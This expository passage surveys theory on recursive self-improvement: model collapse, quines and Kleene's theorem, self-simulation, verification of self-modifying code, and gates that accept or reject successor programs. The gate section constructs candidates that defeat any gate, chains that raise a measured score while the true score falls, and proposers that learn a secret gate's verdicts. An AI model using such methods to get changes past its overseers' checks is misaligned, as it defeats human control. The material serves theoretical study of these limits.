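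R₁ also has to write R₂ only once. Solving a thousand problems like X would take R₁ about 32,000 years directly, but 17 minutes and one second if it writes R₂ first. Yudkowsky compares the "already as smart" argument to saying that Einstein's mother must have been a great physicist.

Part of the argument still holds. If a program gets no outside information and has no limit on time or memory, it and all its successors form one long computation, so the chain can never solve a problem that version 1 could not eventually have solved. This is Denis's point that a fixed program can do the work of the whole chain.

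Mahoney's sentence is also about testing, and five days later he suggested a way around that part, using tests that are hard to solve but easy to check. One of his examples was factoring the product of two random 1,000-digit primes. A program that cannot find the factors can still check a successor's answer by multiplying them. Mahoney was not satisfied, because nobody has proved that factoring is hard, and he thought that choosing hard problems takes as much intelligence as solving them. But even without such a proof, if a program fails to solve a problem and its successor solves it in the same time, the result shows that the successor is better at that problem.

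### Language models trained on their own output

A language model learns from a large body of text to predict how text continues. It can also generate text, so one model can produce the training data for the next. Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*, argues that a chain of models trained this way must degenerate. In his setup, a share α of each round's training data is fresh data from the real world, and the current model generates the rest. Each round uses a finite sample, which the next model fits as closely as possible. Zenil takes real autonomy to mean that α shrinks towards zero.

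He derives two kinds of damage, which researchers together call *model collapse*. One is a loss of variety. Suppose a rare word makes up one in 10,000 words of the model's output. A sample of 10,000 words then has a 37% chance of missing it. If the next model gives probability zero to any word missing from its sample, the word can never come back.

The other is drift, in which each round adds a small random error to the model's averages and nothing corrects it without fresh data. After 100 rounds the variance, the average squared error, is 100 times that of one round. Even a modest amount of fresh data keeps the variance from growing indefinitely. With α fixed at 0.1, it levels off at a little over five times that of one round.

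Zenil cites experiments that show the same pattern. Language models and image generators trained on the output of earlier models lost variety, starting with the rarest cases. But Finzi and colleagues cite several studies in which synthetic data made models more capable. Both findings can be true because the result depends on how people select the synthetic data and what they mix it with.

Zenil's proof similarly depends on its premises. For instance, it assumes that each round discards the old data. Suppose instead that each round adds a sample of the same size to a pool that still contains the original data, and that the next model copies the pool's average. The error added in round k then shrinks in proportion to 1/k, and the total variance never exceeds about 1.64 times that of one round, even though the share of real data in the pool approaches zero. The premise about fitting the sample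 is also strong, since practical language models usually give some probability to words missing from the sample.

The strongest part of the argument is the data-processing inequality, a standard theorem. It implies that a model trained only on its predecessor's output cannot have more statistical information about the real world than its predecessor had. Zenil infers that intelligence cannot grow either. Like Anton's argument, this inference treats information and ability as the same thing.

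Adding more models doesn't remove the limit on information. Zenil extends his result to groups of models that learn from one another, and *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion using Kolmogorov complexity. A finite group of fixed programs that receives nothing from outside is a larger fixed program. The paper proposes persistent external memory as part of a solution. This adds information in Kolmogorov's sense only if the memory holds something from outside the group, because memory that only the group writes to is part of the same closed system.

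A checker can improve a successor's training data without supplying fresh data. Suppose a model gets 60 out of 100 sums right. A successor trained on all the answers learns the mistakes too. A small program that redoes the sums can discard the 40 wrong answers, so the successor trains only on correct ones. This takes computing time but adds no information in Kolmogorov's sense, because the checker could have been part of version 1 from the start.

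Zenil accepts that an exact checker, such as a game engine or a compiler, can make self-improvement possible, as in AlphaZero. He argues that no such checker exists for open-ended language and reasoning about the world. A learned checker may degenerate along with the model it evaluates, and a model checked by a crude rule may learn to satisfy the rule without doing the task. His conclusion therefore does not cover formal mathematics or programming tasks with an exact test of success, where much self-improvement could take place.

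Zenil later revised the paper under the title *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors*. In the revision, the question is whether a proposed change survives a test whose outcome the model's current beliefs do not settle in advance. The paper reports an experiment with 48 hidden rules, each generating a sequence of zeros and ones. A program received eight bits of a sequence, chose a rule that fitted them, and then added one bit to its evidence in each of 14 rounds. When its chosen rule supplied the extra bits, it predicted the next 64 bits with an accuracy of 0.538, barely better than guessing, and found the hidden rule in only one case, although its choice fitted all the evidence it had accepted. When the true sequence supplied bits at random positions, accuracy rose to 0.990 and the program found 42 of the 48 rules. When the program could request the bits it was most uncertain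 about, it found all 48.

The size of the difference is not surprising, because the hidden rules came from a collection of 11,250, and picking one takes about 13.5 bits if all are equally likely. Eight bits are too few, but adding 14 true ones usually provides enough. The experiment shows that a program cannot learn facts about the world by agreeing with itself. It does not test a checker that supplies no new facts, like the one that redoes the sums.

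Another experiment in the revised paper comes closer to that question. It kept the evidence fixed at 16 bits while the program searched larger and larger sets of rules. Predictions improved as the search widened, so more computation helped without any new observations. At the widest setting, averaging over all the rules that fitted the evidence gave an accuracy of 0.748, compared with 0.544 for a small neural network trained on the same 16 bits. The comparison with the network is less informative because the rules the program searched included the right one from the start.

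## How a program can read, simulate and change its own code

Mahoney's counter prints an altered copy of its own text, and it isn't obvious how a program can do that. Yampolskiy counts self-reference among the obstacles to recursive self-improvement. He argues that a system needs all of its memory to model itself, which leaves no room to record the result. Adding memory doesn't help, because any memory the system can write to becomes part of what it must model. This leads to an endless regress of self-models, each inside the last.

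A program can print its own source code without containing a complete literal copy of it. No such copy could fit, because any text stored in the program must be shorter than the program, which also contains the instruction to print. The program can instead store a shorter text and rebuild the whole from it.

### A program that prints its own text

Programmers use the word *quine* for a program that prints exactly its own text without reading it from anywhere. Here is one in Python:

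```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template named `s`, with a gap marked `%r` where Python will insert a text in quotation marks. In the template, `\n` stands for a line break and `%%` for a single percent sign. The second line fills the gap with the template itself and prints the result. The output therefore reproduces the whole program, with `s = ` and the template in quotation marks on the first line and `print(s % s)` on the second.

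The program has 40 characters, counting the line break, and the template takes up 21 of them. The program avoids an infinite regress by using the template twice, once as a pattern to fill in and once as the text to copy, so the template needs only a gap where the copy will go.

Once a program has its own text, it can treat it like any other data. If the second line is `print(len(s % s))` and the template changes to match, the program prints 50, its own length. The part of Mahoney's counter that writes the successor needs only one more line:

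```
i = 1
s = 'i = %d\ns = %r\nprint(s %% (i + 1, s))'
print(s % (i + 1, s))
```

This prints the same three lines with `i = 2` at the top, and running those prints the version with `i = 3`.

In 1938 the logician Stephen Kleene proved that the trick works for any task. Jones (2013), in *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability*, states Kleene's second recursion theorem in terms of programs. Take any program p with two inputs, a program text and some data d. Then there is a program p\* with one input such that, for every d,

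p\*(d) = p(p\*, d).

Running p\* on d gives the same result as running p on the text of p\* together with d. A programmer can therefore write a program that takes its own source code as an input, and the theorem guarantees that there is a version that works without being given it.

The proof works like the quine. It uses a function, spec(q, x), which takes a two-input program q and returns a one-input program with x built in as the first input. The program r takes inputs q and d, computes spec(q, q), and runs p on the result and d. The program p\* is defined as spec(r, r). Running p\* on d therefore runs r on its own text and d, which in turn runs p on spec(r, r) and d. Since spec(r, r) is p\*, p receives p\* itself as its first input. As in the quine, r is the template, and building r's own text into it fills the gap.

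Jones shows that, with suitable data structures, a program can get its own text in a fixed number of steps. In practice, most programs can simply read their own file.

Neither method lets a program understand what its code does. Yampolskiy observes that a squirrel can't understand how a squirrel's brain works, and suggests that a system might lose the ability to understand itself as it becomes more complex. Kleene's theorem doesn't rule this out, since a quine copies itself without analysing anything.

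### Von Neumann's machine

Von Neumann used the same idea for physical machines. He described it in a December 1949 lecture at the University of Illinois, published after his death in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). He began with an apparent contradiction. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, and a machine that builds another seems to need a full description of it as well as rules for building it, so each generation should be simpler than the last. Yet living things have offspring as complicated as themselves, and have become far more complicated through evolution.

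Von Neumann's imaginary machine floats among an unlimited supply of simple parts, such as girders, switches and muscles. It carries a description of a machine on a chain of parts that works like a punched tape. Unit A builds any machine from its description, unit B copies any description, and unit C controls the other two. C first makes B copy the tape, then makes A build the machine that the tape describes, which uses up one copy. Finally, C attaches the other copy to the new machine and releases it.

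If the tape describes A, B and C together, the new machine is a complete copy of the old one, with its own tape. Von Neumann insisted that this isn't circular, because A, B and C work with any description, and one can design them before choosing the description.

The parent can also build something more complicated than itself. If the tape describes A, B, C and a further unit D, the offspring has a unit that the parent lacks. A random change in the description of D passes to all later generations, but a change in the description of A, B or C usually leaves the next generation sterile.

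Von Neumann concluded that machines can do this only above a critical size. With one or two dozen kinds of simple part, he guessed that the critical number of parts is in the millions, but he had no good estimate and said the number depends on how one defines the parts. That dependence explains why a quine can be so small: the computer and the Python software perform most of the functions that his machine has to perform for itself. By complexity he meant roughly "the potentiality to do things", so his threshold doesn't conflict with the log n limit on Kolmogorov complexity.

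Von Neumann wanted more than copying, which growing crystals also do. Binghamton University's *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* describes his threshold as the minimum complexity needed for evolution by natural selection. A machine above this threshold can pass on a useful change, but something else has to determine which changes are useful.

Not every physical system that can run all programs can also support self-copying machines. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová, 2025) describes a cellular automaton that can run any Turing machine, but whose computing heads stop when they meet or when one enters a cell that another has marked. A head can compute anything on its own stretch of cells, including a description of itself, but no active pattern can multiply. Software rarely has this difficulty because an operating system will start a new program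 on request, though a program that writes its successor's code still needs something to run it.

### Simulate, score, modify

In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) use Kleene's theorem to construct a program designed to improve itself. The program simulates its own source code for at most T steps and records the run. It then scores the record, changes the source code based on the score, and outputs the changed code as its successor. They call the self-simulation *introspection*, a term that here implies nothing about consciousness.

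They need the limit T because their version of Kleene's theorem applies only to functions that always return an answer. An unlimited simulation returns no answer if the simulated program never stops, and because of the halting problem, no test can identify all such programs beforehand. Jones's version of the theorem also covers functions that don't always return an answer, so a program that simulates itself without limit does exist. But it is useless, because its copy also begins by simulating itself, as does the copy's copy, and the program never scores anything. With a limit, the simulation always ends, but the score reflects only the first T steps.

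The limit also ends Yampolskiy's regress. Suppose T is a million steps and simulating one step takes ten. The copy gets a million steps, its own copy at most 100,000, and the next at most 10,000, so there can be no more than seven levels. The memory needed is also limited, because a Turing machine writes on at most one cell per step. Simulating T steps therefore takes room for the program's text, at most T further cells and some bookkeeping. A program still can't keep a complete, current model of all its memory inside that same memory, but self-improvement doesn't require one.

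A program gets no useful information from simulating its whole loop. Recording T steps takes more than T steps, so a copy that starts by simulating itself runs out of time before it reaches the scoring, and the record contains only the beginning of another simulation. The program has to simulate the part of itself that does its task instead. If the task is sorting, for example, it can run its sorting routine on a test list, count the steps, try a different routine and keep the faster one.

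### What the theorems prove

Each program in this construction consists of a description and a body, which contains the simulator, the settings and everything else. After changing the body, the program writes a new description to match. Its successor can therefore read its own code just as well, without another use of Kleene's theorem.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a program with this layout can turn into any other program in a finite number of self-modifications. It can even replace its own simulator, by storing the new one as data, passing control to it and then overwriting the old one. But the proof uses a scoring step that accepts everything and a modifying step that goes through all possible texts in order, so it doesn't show that such a program would improve itself.

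Zhang and colleagues also choose the modifying step in their proof to suit the target. Any one program has a single successor, determined by its own modifying step, and may never reach most other texts. For example, a program that only ever adds one to a number will count forever. The theorem therefore supports the conclusion that the layout alone doesn't protect a safety rule inside a program, and that the rule's survival depends on how the program modifies itself. Zhang and colleagues go further than the theorem supports when they infer that no such rule is secure against self-modification.

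A second theorem gives a converse. If a finite program receives none of its own text from outside and can work out and make any prescribed edit to any part of itself, then it must contain a description of itself and a part that expands the description. This is because even an edit that changes nothing requires the program to output its whole text, and it has no room for a literal copy. The theorem doesn't cover programs that read their text from a file.

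Zhang and colleagues conjecture that a program must be able to simulate itself to keep modifying itself. They offer this *introspection threshold conjecture* as a counterpart to von Neumann's critical size, but neither theorem proves it. Taken literally, it looks false, because Mahoney's counter keeps modifying itself forever without simulating itself. The conjecture may hold for harder goals, but the paper doesn't prove this. Even if it is true, a program that can simulate itself would not necessarily perform better, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

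### How well language models know themselves

Zhang and colleagues judge that present language models have only "quasi-introspection", meaning partial and unreliable knowledge of themselves. The experiments they review had mixed results. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) found that larger models are better at judging whether their own answers are right. Binder and colleagues (2025) reported that a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained to predict the first model's behaviour. But Song and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models on grammar and found no sign that a model has privileged access to its own judgements.

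Models have also had trouble using what they know about themselves. Huang and colleagues (2024) found that, without outside feedback, models often did worse after revising their own reasoning. The gains from Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers, levelled off after a few rounds. Most of this evidence dates from 2025 or earlier, so it may understate what current models can do.

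The paper also gives structural reasons. A language model's abilities lie in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. An agent that rewrites only its scaffold leaves the weights unchanged, so it modifies only part of itself. The weights are also far too numerous to fit into the text a model can read at once. Zhang and colleagues argue that, because weights are numerical, a model could describe itself only approximately, and the errors would build up from one version to the next.

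The point about scaffolds is sound, but the other two are weaker. Computers store weights as bits, so a program can copy them exactly. It doesn't have to read them all at once, just as a quine can copy its template without interpreting it. Tan and colleagues' system already revises a model's parameters. It is harder to predict how a change to billions of numbers will affect the model's behaviour without making the change and testing the result.

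### The cost of looking ahead

A simulation normally takes longer than the run it imitates, because the simulator needs several steps to look up and carry out each instruction, and nesting simulations multiplies the delay. Jones describes an attempt to use Kleene's construction to compute factorials, such as 4! = 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. To compute n!, the program ended up with n interpreters running one inside another, and the time grew exponentially with n. If each level is ten times slower than the last, a single step at the tenth level takes ten billion steps. The researchers solved this by adding a symbol to the language that stands for the text of the running program, and by sending each new call straight to the interpreter already running. The time then grew only in proportion to n.

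Some programs can be predicted faster than they can be simulated. A program that adds 1 to a number a million times takes a million steps, but adding a million once gives the same result. No such shortcut works for every program, however. Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, shows this for programs that must answer yes or no within a time limit, where failing to answer in time counts as no. If a method could always predict the answer within that limit, a program could apply the method to itself and give the opposite answer, making the prediction wrong. Any fully general method must therefore sometimes take longer than the program it predicts.

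Lloyd also writes that predicting a decision takes at least as much effort "on average" as making it, but the argument shows only that some decisions are that hard to predict. Yampolskiy similarly says that an agent cannot predict what it will think without thinking it first, which is true of only some computations.

When a program simulates its successor, the slowdown matters most if a change takes a long time to improve performance. Suppose that a new way of organising memory helps only after a week of use. A simulation that runs ten times slower would take ten weeks to show the gain, while running the successor itself as a trial would take one. An hour's trial would be quicker, but it would miss the gain because it yields only a bounded score, a measure of performance within a fixed time limit.

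### Checking code that changes as it runs

Another way to find out what a program will do is to analyse its text. Many tools begin by drawing a *control-flow graph*, a diagram with arrows from each instruction to those that may run next. They then follow the arrows to check, for example, that no path leads to a division by zero. This works only if the instructions stay the same. Consider a program whose first two memory cells hold these instructions:

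1. Write "jump to 20" into cell 2.
2. Jump to 10.

A graph based on this text has an arrow from cell 2 to cell 10. But by the time the computer reaches cell 2, the cell holds a different instruction, and the program continues at cell 20. The tool would check the code at cell 10, which never runs, and might skip the code at cell 20 as unreachable. A program can also compute its new instructions from its input, so they may not appear anywhere in the original text.

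*LTL Model Checking of Self Modifying Code* (2019) cites work by Bonfante and colleagues showing that a self-modifying program can be rewritten so that it no longer modifies itself. This fits Denis's point that code and data are interchangeable, but the rewrite may not make the program easier to analyse. If the rewritten program is an interpreter that stores the old instructions as data, its control-flow graph is correct but is the same whatever those instructions are.

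Some tools don't need a ready-made graph. One is MCDASH, which Lal, Lim and Reps built to check machine code directly and extended to self-modifying programs. Other methods calculate a set of memory states that includes every state the program can reach, and possibly some that it can't. If no state in the set breaks a rule, the program never breaks it, but a state that does break the rule may be a false alarm because the program may never reach it.

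Mathematical proof can give stronger guarantees. Hoare logic, a standard method for proving programs correct, involves proving that if one condition holds before a piece of code runs, another holds afterwards. Such proofs traditionally relied on the assumption that code in memory never changes. Cai, Shao and Vaynberg dropped this assumption in 2007 and treated code as ordinary data. Their method lets people reason about one region of memory at a time, and each proof stays valid as long as nothing outside that region interferes. They used a proof assistant, software that checks every step of a proof, to confirm the method and apply it to examples that run on ordinary processors.

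Such a proof guarantees the stated property, provided that the processor behaves as the model assumes. The main restriction is the labour involved. *LTL Model Checking of Self Modifying Code* notes that a person has to supply the invariants, which are conditions that must hold whenever the program reaches a given point. For self-modifying code, these must account for which instructions memory may contain at that point. *Relational Hoare Logic for Realistically Modelled Machine Code* (2025) presents a related method in which each proof sets bounds on what the code may change. If those bounds exclude the memory that holds the code, the code stays fixed and ordinary reasoning applies.

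A proof can cover code that doesn't exist yet. Myreen's *Verified Just-In-Time Compiler on x86* proves the correctness of a compiler that writes machine code while a program is running, including a version that produces the code piece by piece on demand. The proof accounts for the instruction cache, a small store in the processor that may still hold an old instruction after the program has overwritten it in memory. This comes close to verifying a program that improves only its own speed. But the compiler's rules never change, and its output is correct if it does what the original program specified. A successor that is meant to behave differently needs a new specification.

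Verifying real code that rewrites itself freely is still at an early stage. *Smocq* (Buzzetti, 2026) extends a proof tool to programs that overwrite parts of individual instructions. It gives a detailed proof for a toy program, but only a sketch for a realistic *hot patcher*, which updates software without stopping it.

A self-improving system can avoid part of the problem by writing its successor to a new file. Each version then stays the same while it runs, and ordinary tools can examine it before it starts. But a proof about one version carries over to the next only if it covers everything the first version might write. If a language model writes the changes, it is hard to specify more than loose conditions in advance, such as which folders the program may write to.

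## Deciding whether a change is an improvement

After a system writes its successor to a new file, something has to decide whether the successor takes over. In the model that Moser and colleagues use, a program called a *gate* decides. It reads the current program p and a candidate q, always stops, and either accepts or rejects q. Test suites, automated code reviewers and reward models (neural networks trained to rate answers) can all serve as gates.

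A gate decides whether to accept a candidate program, and its decisions are judged by the *true score*, which depends on what a program does, however long it runs. This score may be impossible to compute. A gate is *sound* if every candidate it accepts has a higher true score than the current program, and *complete* if it accepts every candidate with a higher true score. Either property is easy to achieve alone, because a gate that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete.

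### A candidate that defeats the gate

No gate has both properties, even when the true score is very simple. Suppose a program scores 1 if it eventually prints 1 when given the input 0, and otherwise scores 0. Let p be a program that prints 0, so its score is 0. For any gate, consider this candidate q:

*Run the gate on p and this whole text. If the gate accepts, print 0. If it rejects, print 1.*

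Such a program exists by Kleene's theorem, because q needs only its own text and the gate's. The gate always stops, so it must either accept or reject q. If it accepts q, then q prints 0 and is no better than p, so the gate is not sound. If it rejects q, then q prints 1 and is a real improvement, so the gate is not complete.

Adding a special rule for q doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the gate rejects q, and its designer changes it to accept q. The new gate is right about q, because q still runs the old gate and so prints 1. But applying the same recipe to the new gate produces another candidate that the new gate misjudges.

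The proof works for almost any true score, as long as the score depends only on a program's behaviour and some possible behaviours score higher than others. Examples include the success rate on a set of tasks and the average reward in a simulated world.

Moser and colleagues consider a *searcher*, whose task might seem easier than a gate's because it doesn't have to judge every candidate. It receives p and the code of a proposer, a program that lists candidates. The searcher must always stop. If the list contains any improvements, it must return one of them, though it may miss others. Otherwise, it must report that it found none.

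This is impossible too. Let the proposer's list begin with a candidate q, followed by endless copies of p. When q runs, it runs the searcher on p and the proposer's code, then prints 0 if the searcher returns q and 1 otherwise. If the searcher returns q, it has chosen a program no better than p. If it doesn't, q is the only improvement on the list, and the searcher has either returned a copy of p or wrongly reported that the list contains no improvement. Reading the proposer's code doesn't help the searcher, because q depends on what the searcher does with that code.

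### Coin flips, secrecy and human judges

The theorem also rules out a gate that tosses coins to stop q predicting its verdict, if the gate stops whatever the coins show and gives the right answer with a probability of at least two thirds for every pair of programs. Because the gate always stops, only finitely many sequences of tosses can occur for a given pair, and another program can go through them all. With at most ten tosses, for example, it needs to try at most 1,024 sequences. It accepts the candidate if the gate accepts in at least half of the cases, weighted by their probability. This second program uses no coins and is always right, which the theorem has shown to be impossible.

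Keeping the gate's code secret makes the program q harder to write, but q still exists, so the gate still isn't both sound and complete. Moser and colleagues call secrecy a defence against a particular attacker. Secrecy also weakens with use, because a proposer can learn to predict the gate from its past verdicts. A builder may still find secrecy worthwhile, since a bad candidate does no harm if nobody submits it. A gate with a memory has the same weakness as one without, because in each memory state there is a candidate it would misjudge.

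The theorems don't cover gates that consult a person, because a person isn't a program that always stops with an answer. People can still be unreliable judges. For example, a candidate might look for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture and print 1 if it finds one. It improves on p only if the conjecture is false, and nobody knows a method that is certain to settle whether it is.

### What the theorems add to Rice's theorem

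Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their methods are classical and that their result about gates nearly restates Rice's theorem. Zhang and colleagues also prove that improvement is undecidable in general, in their work on programs that simulate themselves. Moser and colleagues count the explicit candidate q as an addition, since Rice's theorem shows only that no perfect checker exists. But one standard proof of Rice's theorem uses Kleene's theorem to build such a program. The result about searchers adds more, because Rice's theorem doesn't cover finding one good candidate on a list.

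All these results concern the worst case. Every gate fails on some candidate, but a real system may never produce a candidate that its gate misjudges. Even with a gate that misses most improvements, a system could improve for years. Yampolskiy overstates Rice's theorem when he says that it is impossible to test an arbitrarily chosen program for a property such as being very intelligent. The theorem rules out only a single test that works for every program. He adds that programs designed with a specific goal in mind avoid the problem.

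### A time limit and its price

The searcher can provide both guarantees if it considers a finite number of candidates, limits the steps the proposer may take to write each one, and compares programs by their bounded scores, each measured within a fixed number of steps. It runs the current program and every candidate up to the limit, then returns the first candidate that scores higher. With 100 candidates and a limit of a million steps for writing and for running each one, it simulates at most 201 million steps. It returns only a candidate with a higher bounded score than the current program, and it always finds one if the proposer writes every candidate in time and at least one scores higher.

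The self-referring candidate no longer works. To compute the verdict, q would have to run the searcher, which runs q for up to a million steps. That takes q past its own limit, so its bounded score is 0. The limits can vary, for instance by growing with the size of the program, as long as the searcher can calculate them in advance.

Moser and colleagues extend this to programs that interact with an environment, such as a game or a simulated customer. Their proof needs a fixed number of rounds, finitely many actions and observations, a time limit for each action, and probabilities and rewards that a computer can calculate exactly. Few real environments satisfy all of these conditions, so in practice a gate has to estimate the score.

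Even with exact calculations, the guarantee covers only the bounded score. Moser and colleagues construct a chain in which every accepted change raises the bounded score and lowers the true one. Suppose both scores count how many of six tasks a program solves, but the bounded score excludes solutions found after the time limit. In the table, "fast" means a correct answer within the limit and "slow" means a correct answer after it.

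| Version | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Task 6 | Bounded score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | slow | slow | slow | slow | slow | slow | 0 | 6 |
| After round 1 | fast | slow | slow | slow | slow | wrong | 1 | 5 |
| After round 2 | fast | fast | slow | slow | wrong | wrong | 2 | 4 |
| After round 3 | fast | fast | fast | wrong | wrong | wrong | 3 | 3 |

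Each round speeds up one task and breaks another. The gate detects the gain but not the loss, because slow answers and wrong answers both score zero. This can happen without anyone trying to deceive the gate, and none of the programs refers to itself.

How much this matters depends on whether slow answers are worth anything. For a user who can't wait beyond the limit, the last version is better than the original. In this example, the true score also can't fall below the bounded score, because an answer that is correct within the limit is also correct without one. Once the bounded score reaches 3, the true score must be at least 3. This guarantee fails if the gate's tests can pass a wrong answer.

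Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer time limit. With enough time for the slow answers, the four versions would score 6, 5, 4 and 3, revealing the decline. But whatever limit the evaluator chooses, a program can exceed it, so no fixed limit rules out the problem. Moser and colleagues do not establish how quickly the true score can fall if the proposer adapts to the schedule of these checks.

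Yampolskiy similarly argues that bugs that don't affect performance are hard to detect, so they can accumulate over many generations until together they make the system fail or misjudge its successors.

### Rare mistakes over many rounds

Most practical gates make occasional mistakes, which add up over many rounds. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, considers gates that use measured features to classify proposed changes as safe or unsafe, when the features of safe and unsafe changes partly overlap. Such a gate can let fewer unsafe changes through only by rejecting more safe ones.

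Suppose that the measurements of safe and unsafe changes follow bell curves whose centres are one standard deviation apart, with safe changes scoring higher on average. The system will propose a million changes, and its designer wants to expect at most one false acceptance even if all of them are unsafe. The gate's threshold must then lie 4.75 standard deviations above the average unsafe change, which is 3.75 above the average safe one. If all million proposals are safe, the gate accepts only about 87 of them. With a billion safe proposals and the same limit on expected false acceptances, it accepts about 290. A gate that never accepts an unsafe change, and can prove that half of the safe ones are safe, would accept 500,000 of a million safe proposals.

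Scrivens also proves that in a chain that never ends, if the permitted risk in round n shrinks like 1/n², or like 1/n^p for any p > 1, the total risk is finite, but so is the expected number of safe changes the gate accepts. The proof doesn't cover risks that shrink more slowly but still have a finite total, and for some of these a gate can in principle keep accepting safe changes forever.

The same arithmetic applies to a gate meant to separate improvements from other changes. In both cases, it holds only if the gate can't get better measurements. If the overlap comes from random noise, averaging 25 independent measurements moves the centres from one standard deviation apart to five, and the gate in the example then accepts about 60% of the safe changes. Repeating the measurements doesn't help if the two kinds of change are alike in the features being measured.

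### When a learner no longer needs its teacher

A system that improves with outside help must also decide whether it has learned enough to continue alone. Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, works out when it can be certain that it has. In the model, a learner tries to discover a hidden rule that assigns 0 or 1 to every whole number. It may ask a teacher about any number, and the teacher is always right.

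In Lu's example, the learner knows that the rule looks only at the last three binary digits. The rule picks some of these digits and gives 0 if their sum is even and 1 if it is odd. There are eight such rules, one for each choice of digits. The hidden rule uses the last two digits. The learner asks about 3, 5 and 6, then finds that a rule using only the third digit from the end also fits the answers.

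| Number | Last three binary digits | Hidden rule | Other rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 011 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 101 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 110 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 001 | 1 | 0 |

The learner learned nothing by asking about 6. Adding the binary digits of 3 and 5 in each position, without carrying, gives the digits of 6, so under any of the eight rules the answer for 6 follows from the answers for 3 and 5. Here it had to be 1. If the learner asks about 1 instead, it can work out the answer for every whole number, including those it never asked about, and no longer needs the teacher.

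Two questions would not have been enough, because two answers of 0 or 1 can distinguish at most four rules. Lu proves that the same approach works for any number of digits. The learner is finished exactly when the answers it has determine all the others. It can rewrite its own method of choosing questions along the way, provided that a fixed check rejects redundant questions and supplies a useful one when the method fails to.

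The learner can be certain because it knows that the rule looks only at three digits. Otherwise, it couldn't exclude a rule that behaves differently from some large number onwards. Lu also proves that no program can always work out the necessary knowledge from the code of the possible rules, even if there are only two. Suppose one rule always gives 0, and the other gives 1 for the number t if some program e stops within t steps, and 0 otherwise. Both rules are easy to compute. But if e stops only after a trillion steps, the rules agree on every number below a trillion, and if e never stops, they always agree. A program that could always list enough test numbers to tell two such rules apart, if they differ at all, would solve the halting problem.

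Lu's experiments with larger versions of the problem show that a simple stopping rule can be misleading. One learner dismissed the teacher when its own predictions stopped changing. In one setting, its error rate was still above the 2% target when it did this in 193 of 600 trials. Learners that tested their predictions on fresh examples did better. In a setting where some kinds of input were very rare, they dismissed the teacher in about 91% of trials, with an average error rate of 0.3% and no case above 2%. Those learners could still be wrong about some of the rare inputs, so they had good evidence of a low error rate but no proof that they had found the right rule.

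Another experiment let a program revise how it chose its questions and keep the revisions that scored higher on a sample. At first, some of the revisions it kept raised the score on the sample without changing the share of all inputs whose answers the program could be sure of. The revisions helped after the mix of inputs changed. In the larger version of the problem, the average share was then about 50%, compared with 9% for a program that kept its old method. A simple fixed procedure that chose the best question for the current sample reached 53% with much less computation.

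### Tests that are hard to pass and easy to check

The quality of the test also limits practical systems. Shen, Burkhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Who evaluates the evaluator*, observe that self-improving systems tend to get better for a while and then level off. In their experience, where a system levels off depends on how good it is and how well its makers measure improvement. Their example is a coding agent that edits its own code and keeps whichever version passes more tests. If two versions both pass every test, the agent cannot choose between them.

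Besides factoring, Mahoney's list of tasks that are hard to solve but easy to check included finding some numbers in a given set that add up to 0, proving theorems, winning at chess, and writing a shorter program that prints a particular snapshot of Wikipedia. The Wikipedia task provides a good test for deciding whether to accept a change. The test runs the new program up to a time limit and accepts it if its output matches the snapshot and it is shorter than the current program, so every program it accepts is an improvement by that measure.

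In the chess version, a parent makes a randomly modified copy of itself, the two play, and the loser dies. Mahoney worried that the players might eventually solve chess. He also saw that the child might break the agreement and kill its parent after losing its queen.

He then proposed that the agents invent their own problems, which need only be easy to check. His example was to find the number x for which A + x = B, with A and B chosen at random. He suspected that this would fail too, because random changes make most children worse and the contest might not detect intelligence well enough to compensate. Longer contests can reduce the errors that are due to luck. Suppose that a child wins 45% of its games against its parent, with no draws. It replaces the parent 45% of the time if they play one game, about 16% of the time if they play 101, and less than 0.1% of the time if they play 1,001,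 which takes about a thousand times as much computation as one game. But if the problems are as easy as subtraction, even a long contest will not show which program is better at anything else.

Microsoft Research's *AI self-play for algorithm design* describes a later system, built on a similar idea, that writes programming puzzles without knowing the solutions. It can do this because a short program can check any proposed answer. Puzzles in this format range from trivial exercises to major open problems, and include factoring and the Tower of Hanoi.

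### Are any problems provably hard?

Mahoney's deeper objection was that "there are no provably hard problems." He argued that people call a problem hard because many have tried and failed to solve it, so solving it shows only that the solver is slightly more intelligent than those who failed.

The claim is false as stated. It contradicts the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns had proved more than forty years earlier, in 1965. The theorem implies that some problems can be solved with more time but not with less. One example is deciding whether a program of n bits, given its own text, prints 1 within 2ⁿ steps. Running the program for that long gives the answer. Suppose a much faster program F always answered correctly. Another program could then use F to predict its own answer and print the opposite, which would make F wrong. F therefore can't exist, by the same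 kind of contradiction as with the gate.

In chess, for example, deciding who can force a win takes exponential time when the game is extended to boards of any size, as Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981. No program can do it for every position in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the board's width n, such as n² or n³. The theorem doesn't apply to the ordinary board, which has a finite number of positions, so in principle a huge table could list the right answer for each of them.

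Mahoney's tests have to be easy to check as well as hard to solve, and nobody knows a quick way to check a claim about who can force a win on a large board. The P versus NP question is essentially whether any problem with quickly checkable solutions is hard to solve. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed proof of a "yes" that quickly. Most computer scientists expect the two classes to differ, but the question was still open in late November 2026, as Basu and Sabin (2026) report in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*.

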